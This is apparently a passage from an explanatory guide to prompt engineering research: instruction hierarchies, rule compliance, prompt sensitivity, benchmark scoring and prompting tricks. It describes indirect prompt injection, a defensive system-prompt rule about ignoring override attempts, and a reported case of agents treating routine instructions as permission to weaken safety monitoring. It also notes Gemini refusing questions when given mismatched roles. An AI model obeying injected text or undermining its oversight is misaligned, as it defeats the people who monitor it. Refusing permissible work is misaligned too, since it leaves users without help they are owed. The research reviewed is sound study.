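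Four ranks may be too few for agents. Coding agents, for instance, can read several instruction files with different degrees of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) introduces a test of 853 agent tasks with up to 12 ranks, which the prompt defines. More ranks would still only settle whose instruction takes priority, and wouldn't protect users from an operator whose system prompt covertly tries to sway them.

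### Whether the ranking holds

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the ranking with rules that a program can check. They combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 test cases. The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed only the rule that was supposed to take priority. For the last two columns, they labeled the rules "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" in the prompt and stated which had priority.

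| Model | One rule, no conflict | Conflict, system rule should win | Labels, priority stated in system prompt | Labels, priority stated in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 38.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 37.2 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 70.5 | 80.7 |
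| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 71.4 | 75.1 |

The models could follow the rules, but putting a rule in the system prompt did little to make it override the user's message. Explicitly stating which rule had priority helped much more, and this worked about as well or better when the statement came from the user. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of replies. When the prompt gave neither rule priority, all six models tended to write in lowercase and to produce more sentences rather than fewer. Qwen tended strongly towards answers under 50 words, while Llama 3.1 8B tended towards answers over 300.

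For the conference version of their paper, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) put both rules in the user's message and attributed them to different people. Among replies that obeyed exactly one rule, GPT-4o mini followed a CEO over an intern 70.0% of the time and a large majority of experts over a minority 77.8% of the time. It had followed the system prompt over the user only 47.5% of the time. They conclude that social hierarchies learned from ordinary text influence models more than the system role does, which seems too strong as a general claim. The test swapped the sources, so a model that ignored them should score about 50%. Qwen followed the CEO 54.0% of the time, which is close to that, and Claude did so only 32.4% of the time, so it favored the intern. Only expert consensus had a clear effect in all three models tested.

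Some of these failures may be what an operator would want. An operator who sets a length of 300 words in the system prompt could mean it as a default, and a user who asks for 50 has a good reason to get 50. The models had no instruction on whether users could override the rule.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 conflicts between rules on eight open-weight models. To isolate the effect of the system role, it also ran each conflict with both rules in the user's message. Google's Gemma 4 31B followed a rule 45 percentage points more often when the rule was moved to the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often, so an operator would have done better to put the rule in the user's message. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no effect, probably because its chat format has no separate system role and pastes the system prompt into the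 user's turn.

They could also predict which instruction Llama 3.1 8B would follow before it generated any text. A simple classifier that used the activations at the last token of the prompt was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for one that used only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the instructions. Adding a steering vector built from such classifiers raised the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The steering experiment covered only four conflicts, and the vector had no effect in two of the eight arrangements.

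Newer commercial models do much better. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time when a user's request conflicted with it, and 96.6% of the time when there was no conflict. In conflicts, GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt 98.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, compared with 60.4% for the open-weight Qwen 3 235B.

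Compliance varied widely between rules. Restrictions on topic and opinion held 93.8% of the time and a ban on one particular tool held 89.5%, but a ban on all tools held only 53.2%. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt explicitly told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule. A stricter version that also dictated how to refuse scored 85.0%, but models didn't necessarily break the original rule more often, because replies without the prescribed refusal also failed. The engineer should at least write down which of her rules a user may change.

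Real system prompts are messier than these tests. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 14 prompts based on published ones for custom chatbots, using 239 user messages that either fit the rules or plainly conflicted with them. In one case, a user asked a chatbot restricted to sales emails to write to Apple's chief executive for help canceling a subscription. GPT-4o passed 65.3% of the cases, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini 83.3% and DeepSeek R1 46.9%. R1's chat format put the system prompt at the start of the conversation without marking it as one. Further training on realistic examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 47.3% to 66.9%.

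An engineer who uses another model to grade such tests can get misleading results. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that judge models often prefer a reply that follows the user but breaks the system prompt, and that most of them did worse than random guessing on a set with frequent conflicts of this kind. Mu and colleagues avoided much of the problem by telling their judge exactly which rules to check, and the judge agreed with their own labels on 94% of 134 replies.

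Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. In indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in material the model is only supposed to read, such as a web page or an email. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the common diagnosis that models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data. Both reach the model through one channel, so an instruction to distrust outside text is just more text in that channel. McCauley and colleagues found that models resisted instructions in tool results 69.6% of the time on average, ranging from 5.4% for Qwen 3 235B to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6 on the cases they tried. Since no finite test can rule out a failure, Wallace and colleagues recommend safeguards outside the model as well, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. Even a trusted instruction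 can have a wider effect than its writer intended. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### Many rules at once

A long system prompt can fail even if nothing contradicts it. If a model follows each of 20 rules in 98% of replies, and the failures are independent, it follows all 20 in $0.98^{20} \approx 67\%$ of replies and breaks at least one rule in the other third.

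| Chance of keeping each rule | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

To follow all 20 rules in 95% of replies, the model would have to follow each one about 99.7% of the time, assuming the rules are independent. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o followed single rules, and it followed few of them that reliably. The model always included a title when asked, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. If a prompt combined these two rules with required keywords (98%), forbidden keywords (95%) and bullet points (88%), the model would follow all five about 60% of the time, on the same assumption.

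Real rules aren't independent. One overlong reply, for example, can break both a word limit and a sentence limit. The model would follow all 20 rules in 98% of replies if the rules always failed together, but in only 60% if no two ever did, because the 20 separate failure rates of 2% would add up to 40%. The 67% from the simple calculation is near the bottom of that range.

The bigger problem is that the 98% may fall as rules are added. Rules can conflict, as "be brief" does with "explain every correction", and each new rule adds text that competes for the model's attention. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), the rate at which Llama-70B followed instructions fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten. A weaker Mixtral model went from 56% to 39%. Generating several replies and keeping the best one helped by at most 7 percentage points with two instructions and 4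 with ten. If a model follows a rule 98% of the time when it is alone but 95% of the time when it is one of 20, the chance that a reply follows all 20 is 36% rather than 67%.

Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested much longer lists in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). According to *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), they gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring the reply to include a keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady up to some number of rules and then declined more sharply. A good result with 10 rules is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform with 200. Keywords are also an easy case, since a long enough text can include many of them without contradiction.

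Mu and colleagues tested rules closer to those in a product. They added between 1 and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that" to the system prompt of a text adventure game, then sent messages that triggered them. Even without conflicts, attacks or long documents, the pass rates of all five models fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, although o3-mini did comparatively well. The real chatbot prompts they collected averaged 5.1 checkable rules. Instructions for agents tend to be longer, and those in *AGENTIF* (2025) average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. *AGENTIF* reports that models rarely follow very long instructions perfectly and suggests splitting the work into smaller tasks with shorter instructions.

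A per-rule calculation can also make a prompt look worse than it is. A rule about refunds matters only when someone asks for a refund, so a chatbot with 20 such rules may need only two or three in a typical reply. The engineer can therefore learn more by counting broken rules in realistic conversations than by counting the rules in her prompt.

### Telling a model what not to do

Prompt guides often warn against prohibitions, on the theory that naming a thing makes the model more likely to produce it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied this with 2,500 prompts about single words. Its opening example asks for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The question makes "Paris" very probable, and the ban has to lower that probability. When bans succeeded, they greatly reduced the banned word's probability, but when they failed, they reduced it much less or not at all. The paper rejects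 the simpler explanation that models don't understand negation, and it doesn't claim that the effect occurs in all models.

Other results suggest that prohibitions are only slightly harder than requests when the banned word isn't the obvious answer. GPT-4o avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time, included required ones 98% of the time and obeyed a ban on commas every time. In tests by Geng and colleagues, models told both to include and to avoid the same words tended to avoid them. Long lists are more of a problem. Mu and colleagues found that adding a list of banned words to a system prompt made their test cases considerably harder.

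So a prohibition is weakest when the rest of the prompt makes the banned reply likely. "Don't flatter the user" has to counteract a message that makes praise likely. It also doesn't specify what to write instead, whereas "Name the weakest part of the draft first" makes a specific alternative more probable. The studies here didn't compare such pairs directly, so the engineer would need to test both versions.

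### Long conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, using simulated users who either stated the whole task at once or revealed the details over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details came over several messages. The models lost some of their ability to do the tasks, but performance fell mostly because the same model's results on the same task became much less consistent. Once a model went wrong, it usually didn't recover.

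Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models keep their ability but misjudge what the user wants, and they report a method that greatly reduces the loss. The Bayesian account of in-context learning makes this plausible. An incomplete first message fits several tasks, and a model that answers anyway has to pick one. Its answer then stays in the prompt and counts as evidence for that choice, even after the user adds a detail that points to a different task. The user gets the same result under either explanation, but if Liu and colleagues are right, a model could avoid much of the loss by asking a question before it answers.

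An instruction given at the start of a conversation can lose its effect later. Mu and colleagues placed examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, between the system prompt and the final message, then checked whether the model still obeyed the system prompt. GPT-4o did so in 54.6% of 504 cases and o3-mini in 81.5%. In a closer analysis of their own fine-tuned Llama model, the examples generally caused more failures as separate turns of conversation than in one long message. Adding more examples as separate turns also increased failures.

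Part of the cause may be that attention is diluted as the prompt grows, but that doesn't seem to explain everything, because compliance hardly improved when Mu and colleagues artificially increased attention to the system prompt. The greater harm from separate turns suggests that the model is also continuing a pattern. After twenty exchanges in which the assistant translated whatever it received, the most likely next reply is another translation.

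The same could happen to the engineer's instruction about mistakes. If the model lets several errors pass early in a conversation, its replies become examples of not correcting the user. She can check for this by placing the false statement both in the first message and after 20 agreeable exchanges. A user whose conversation has gone wrong can start a new one with all his requirements in a single message, if he notices the problem and remembers what he asked for.

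## Why small changes in wording change the result

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. For example, a person would read "Point out the user's mistakes" and "If the user gets something wrong, say so" as the same request, but the model receives different tokens, and its replies may differ. The system message blamed for ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 isn't an example, because it made a new request instead of rewording an old one. It can be hard to tell whether a rewording changes the meaning, and some reported sensitivity comes from rewordings that did.

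### Measuring prompt sensitivity

The spread is the difference between a model's scores with the best and worst of several equivalent prompts. In *On the worst prompt performance of large language models* (2024), Cao and colleagues tested models on differently worded versions of the same requests. Sadrieh (2026) reports in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that, by their figures, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with the worst prompts and 45.48 points higher, or 54.86%, with the best.

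Adding another wording can widen the spread but never narrow it, so studies that try more prompts tend to report a larger one. The standard deviation of the scores depends less on a single bad prompt. For the Llama-2-chat models, it rose slightly with size, from 0.133 at 7 billion weights to 0.156 at 70 billion, although the larger model did better on average.

Researchers who compare models also check whether a new wording changes their order. They usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. For $K$ models, with $d_k$ the number of places that model $k$ moves,

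$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

With six models, one swap between neighbors gives 0.94, and three separate swaps give 0.83.

All these measures can miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two wordings:

| Questions (illustrative) | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Right | Right |
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | Wrong | Right |

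The model scores 80% with both wordings, so the spread is zero. But for two of the ten questions, whether the user gets a right answer depends on the wording.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate this effect from the difficulty of the questions. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{brittleness}}$$

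In the example, each of the two questions that flip has a variance of 0.25 and the other eight have none, so the brittleness term, averaged over all ten, is 0.05. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and brittleness makes up 31% of it.

That percentage describes where a model's remaining errors come from, but it is a poor measure of how many there are. If a model gets 99 of 100 questions right under both wordings and the last one right under only one, brittleness makes up about half of the variance, even though the model is extremely reliable.

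Some answers would also change if nobody touched the prompt, because the software picks tokens at random or the provider's servers don't compute exactly the same numbers each time. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, correct for this by running the same prompt twice. They subtract the agreement between the two runs from the agreement between two wordings:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

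If repeated runs of one prompt agree on 96% of items and the two wordings agree on 85%, rewording lowers agreement by 11 points. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their brittleness term includes any random variation and is an upper bound on the effect of wording.

### From example order to stray quotation marks

Researchers found large effects in earlier models. Lu and colleagues (2022) showed that just reordering the examples in a few-shot prompt could change accuracy greatly, and that the best order for one model often didn't suit another. Sclar and colleagues (2024) built FormatSpread, which varies only separators, capitalization and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 points. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and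 their ranking. *POSIX* (2024), which introduced an index of prompt sensitivity, noted that standard benchmarks mostly didn't measure this sensitivity, although users would generally prefer the less sensitive of two models with similar scores.

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues revised in October 2026, tests newer models with a wide range of changes to the prompt. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words, and split or merged words. Padding adds spaces, line breaks or quotation marks to both ends of the prompt. Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanation. Paraphrasing rewrites the question. The table gives the loss from the most harmful change in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

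| Model | Accuracy with original prompt (%) | Word-level (points lost) | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing, the change most like an engineer rewording a line of a prompt, barely lowered most models' scores. GPT-5 was the exception, but the size of its loss is uncertain (95% interval 0.7 to 12.4 points), and it ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and some may have been clearer than the original questions.

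The word-level losses come from messier text than most people type. By default, the software that added typos had a 50% chance of altering each word. Three experts and a judge model checked whether the riskiest word-level changes had removed anything essential, and the judge model found a problem in only 5 of 2,400 cases. So the questions were still answerable, though unpleasant to read.

More surprisingly, padding the prompt with five quotation marks at each end cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Larger models often lost less accuracy from padding, but Qwen3 8B lost more than Qwen3 4B. Model size made little difference to the harm from typos and odd spacing.

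Changing a prompt in one of these ways altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, though many of the shifts in rank were small. The average rank correlation was 0.82 after typos, roughly what three swaps between neighboring models would produce, but only 0.63 after line breaks. Brittleness accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues attribute the high shares on the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks to models scoring at similar levels, which leaves wording as the main remaining difference.

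The results for writing code are less convincing. Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score on the programming test HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, because the model copied the damaged text into its code. If the prompt split "number" into "numbe r", the program did too, and it wouldn't run. The changed prompt hardly seems equivalent to the original, since a programmer usually wants the model to keep the names in the prompt.

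Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character that separates the examples in a few-shot prompt. They tried 30 characters, such as commas, hash signs and line breaks. The gap between the best and worst scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could put any of the three models in first place by choosing the character.

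GPT-4o's score varied most with the separator, from 78.59% with "@" to 32.97% with "?". Most separators worked reasonably well, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance around the model's 69.3% average (standard deviation 8.8). Stating the chosen separator in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points, while line breaks and exclamation marks worked well without being stated. In a dictionary search task, good separators also directed more attention to the tokens needed for the answer.

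The stakes are higher in medicine, but the evidence is weaker. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on reworded exam questions. The models usually handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. In one example, the patient was a 72-year-old smoker with a productive cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The original prompt produced the right diagnosis, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, in the required data format. When synonyms were used, the diagnosis was still right but the field names were wrong. When the sentence structure changed, the model answered "pulmonary edema".

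Some of Alkaeed's rewordings changed the meaning, though. The paper gives "auscultation" and "stethoscope" as a substitution, but auscultation is an examination and a stethoscope is an instrument. A model that changes its answer after such a swap may be responding correctly to the new meaning.

### Why equivalent prompts get different answers

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, trace the problem to the activations. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the activations that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability of the next token $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the change in the output from the slope at $h_0$:

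$$\log\pi(y \mid h_1) - \log\pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log\pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top}(h_1 - h_0)$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of the right-hand side:

$$\big|\Delta \log\pi(y)\big| \lesssim \big\lVert\nabla_h \log\pi(y \mid h_0)\big\rVert \cdot \big\lVert h_1 - h_0\big\rVert$$

The first factor measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the activations, and the second measures how far apart the two prompts are. If they are 0.05 and 20, the log probability can change by up to 1, so the token could become up to about 2.7 times more or less likely. It could also stay just as likely, if the activations differ only in directions that don't affect its probability.

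An image classifier tends to bring pictures of the same kind closer together as it processes them. Liu and Chu expected a language model to do the same with prompts that mean the same thing. Instead, the distance between the prompts grew from layer to layer, from almost 0 to about 70 in Llama 3.2 3B, and the bound grew too. Within each model family, models with higher average bounds were also more sensitive to wording by an existing measure. When Liu and Chu forced the two prompts' activations to match at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell.

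The formula shows that equal outputs aren't guaranteed, but it doesn't explain why a particular rewording changes an answer. A Taylor expansion is also most accurate when the two points are close, so it is least reliable in the later layers, where the distance and the bound are largest. The comparison with image classifiers is loose because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's activations to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is possible only without such scaling. Activations often get larger in later layers, which could explain part of the growth. The experiments covered a single next token in models of at most 4 billion weights.

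The account does help predict which edits are risky. In Qwen1.5 4B, typos moved the activations most, followed by changes in spacing, capitalization or punctuation, and then synonyms. A typo often breaks a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. Changing the order of tokens moved the activations more than replacing one of them. In Brittlebench, damaged words also did far more harm than paraphrases.

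A shift in the activations is also more likely to change the answer when the model's top two answers were close in probability. Suppose a rewording lowers the odds of answer A by 10%. If the model gave A a probability of 51% and B 49%, A drops to about 48% and B becomes the more likely answer. If A started at 95%, it drops to 94.5% and remains the most likely answer. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Alkaeed, that models' answers are more stable when the models are more confident.

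On benchmarks, memorization is another possible cause. If a model saw a test question in training, the original wording has an advantage over any paraphrase. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, suggests this explanation for the 6 to 10 points that two 7-billion-weight models lost on paraphrased questions. Navarro Carranza didn't check whether the questions had been in the training data, and some of the automatic paraphrases added or dropped information.

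### How much of it comes from the scoring

A program that scores a benchmark may mark a correct answer wrong because it doesn't recognize the way it is worded. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such errors account for much of the sensitivity to wording found in earlier studies. The program may search the reply for a fixed pattern, or it may ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. Either method can fail when a new prompt leads the model to phrase the same answer differently.

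The researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark, then rescored the replies using a language model to check whether each reply matched the correct answer, given the question. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. The models' rankings also varied less. The first three rows of the table compare the same four open-weight models under both scoring methods, and the MATH row compares all seven models. For the last column, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

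| Benchmark | Rank correlation, strict scoring | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The MATH row supports their case because its scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions and the judge made no difference, but the last column supports it less well than they suggest. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, almost half of the answers were right with some templates and wrong with others. The software always picked the most likely token, so deliberate random choice can't explain these differences. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses mostly canceled, as in the example with ten questions.

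A model used as a judge is also sensitive to how its instructions are worded. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judge models 880 items with two versions of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges had to answer from a short fixed list, so unexpected synonyms couldn't inflate the result. After subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs, the researchers found that rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The loss was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its coherence rating 91.6% of the time with the same prompt but 73.6% with a reworded one.

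Only the results for coherence and factual accuracy clearly passed the study's threshold of 2 points once the analysis accounted for similarities between models from the same company. The authors had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark that contained errors, including a template that reversed the meaning of yes and no. Nobody independent has checked that the paired instructions in the new version require exactly the same judgment.

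These results contradict those of Hua and colleagues less than they seem to. Comparing a reply with a known correct answer is easier than deciding whether a summary deserves a 3 or a 4, and Hua and colleagues got almost the same scores with a second judge. The risk is greater when the judge has to rate something like tone, so the engineer will face it if she asks a model to rate how deferential each reply is.

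Models that reason before answering may be less sensitive to wording, since they have less need to rely on a question's form. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another assigned an expert role with a detailed method, and a third demanded only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and none of the eight models showed a significant difference between prompts. Scores that high leave little room for variation, but two small models that scored around 60% showed no significant difference either. Ku compared only overall accuracy, so opposite changes on individual questions could have canceled out.

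Other tests found that reasoning had only small or inconsistent benefits. In Brittlebench, three kinds of word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.79 points, or 2.38 points when it was asked to reason step by step. That comparison left out questions where the software couldn't extract an answer, so rigid answer extraction doesn't fully explain the loss. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) had models score texts on different rating scales, and more reasoning made them only slightly less sensitive to the choice of scale. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which tested models that score robots' actions from images, reasoning made GPT-5.1 more robust to paraphrased instructions but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less so.

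Rigid scoring probably explains most of the large swings on multiple-choice tests. It may also have contributed to GPT-4o's 33%, since a question mark is unlikely to have removed half of the model's knowledge. Apart from scoring effects, changes in wording usually shift current models' average accuracy by a few points, with larger changes on individual questions and on ratings. But a format error that only distorts a benchmark score can cause a real failure in a product. If a hospital's software expects a field called "answer" and the model writes "My answer is", as in Alkaeed's example, the doctor never receives the correct diagnosis.

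### Training a model to ignore the wording

The obvious remedy is to train a model on many phrasings of each instruction, but Sadrieh's thesis found a problem with the usual way of doing this. During training, each phrasing produces a gradient, which determines whether each weight should go up or down and by how much. For 57% of the trainable weights, at least two phrasings produced gradients with opposite signs. Averaging the gradients canceled about a fifth of their magnitude.

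Suppose three phrasings would change a weight by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4. The ordinary average is 0.2. Sadrieh's first method, Prompt-TIES, discards very small changes, finds the direction with the most support and averages only the changes in that direction, which gives 0.5. Prompt-DARE discards changes at random instead of by size, enlarges the rest to compensate, and then chooses the direction in the same way. Both methods adapt other researchers' techniques for combining separately trained models.

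Sadrieh tested these methods on four models from two families. In fully fine-tuned models, the methods nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual examples, with little loss of overall accuracy. Training on more phrasings gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably reduce this variation. Two other approaches add a penalty when phrasings lead to different output probabilities or different activations, but their gains on the training data didn't carry over to new data. Liu and Chu's account implies that bringing the activations together should help, so this result is a problem for anyone who hoped to apply the account directly.

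The thesis also shows why searching for one best wording has limits. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and on some tasks the share was over 70%. A phrasing that helped with one question often hurt with another, and few phrasings were best or worst throughout. Finding a good wording is even harder when the prompt also has to work for other tasks or models.

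Someone who can't retrain the model can send it several phrasings of each question and take the most common answer. If each phrasing independently has an 80% chance of producing the right answer to a question, a vote among three raises the chance to 90%. If each has only a 40% chance, the vote lowers it to 35%, so voting makes answers steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Using three phrasings also triples the number of calls to the model.

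*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models could write variations of a prompt but couldn't predict which would work best. This suggests that the engineer has to test wordings herself instead of asking the model to choose one. She could write five versions of her instruction about mistakes and run each one twice on the same messages. If a reply stays the same between runs but changes with the wording, the competing replies to that kind of message probably have similar probabilities. An example of the right reply may help more there than a sixth version of the instruction.

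## Why a prompt that works for one task or model fails on another

A prompting technique that helps with arithmetic may not help with factual questions, and a prompt written for one model may work less well on another. Engineers can't always avoid changing models, because developers retire old ones, sometimes with two months' notice.

### Politeness, threats and expert roles

A group at the Wharton School has tested popular prompting advice in a series called "Prompting Science". Its main test is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people with doctorates in the relevant field answer correctly about 65% of the time. The group asks each question many times to even out random variation between runs.

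*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question", running each version 100 times per question on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. On single questions, the two versions differed by up to 60 percentage points, far more than chance would explain, since the standard error of such a gap is at most about 7 points. But some questions favored one wording and some the other, and the differences balanced out over the whole set. Removing the instruction on answer format did lower scores.

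Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better if you threaten them. *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (2025) tested eight threats, bribes and appeals on five models, including a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. On GPQA, five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant, and the effects were small. Chance alone would produce about two significant results at the usual threshold. A story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by almost 10 points, but no other model showed a notable gain. A fake email about shutting the model down lowered some Gemini scores because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question.

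Google's guide tells users to assign the model a role, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's materials contain examples such as "You are a world-class Python developer." *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested roles on six models with 25 runs per question, using GPQA and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. On GPQA, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain there was 9.8 points, when Gemini 2.5 Flash was told it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained 8.9 points with an engineering expert role. When the role didn't match the subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 runs, usually saying it lacked the expertise.

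The Bayesian account of in-context learning suggests that a role acts as evidence about what kind of text comes next. A doctoral-level physics question already makes an expert's answer likely, so adding "You are a physics expert" changes little. "You are a toddler" is strong evidence for a wrong answer, and low-knowledge roles did often reduce accuracy.

A role can contribute more to tone, because the question itself gives much less information about the tone the user wants. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*, Lennart Meincke says that roles matter less for factual work than people once assumed but are still very useful for shaping a response. Search Engine Journal describes a study in which the models most optimized to follow instructions gained the most in tone and safety from roles but also lost the most factual accuracy. An engineer who tests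 a role only on the quality of the writing could miss the loss of accuracy.

### Why "think step by step" adds less than it did

Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in 2022, added worked solutions to the examples in a few-shot prompt, and users had to write new solutions for each kind of task. The same year, Kojima and colleagues tested a general instruction, "Let's think step by step", which needed no examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this instruction often helped less than a prompt written for the task.

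The sentence helped because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, one pass through its layers. A model that must answer "What is 17 × 24 + 9?" at once does all the arithmetic in the passes that produce the answer. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those results become part of the text it reads, and it only has to add 340, 68 and 9.

Asking a model to reason step by step should help less with a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", which has no intermediate results to write down. A meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues found gains mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks.

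Developers then trained models to write the steps without being asked. In STaR, an early method that Ku describes, a model wrote out its reasoning, and researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. Current reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so makes useful steps more probable, whether or not the prompt asks for them.

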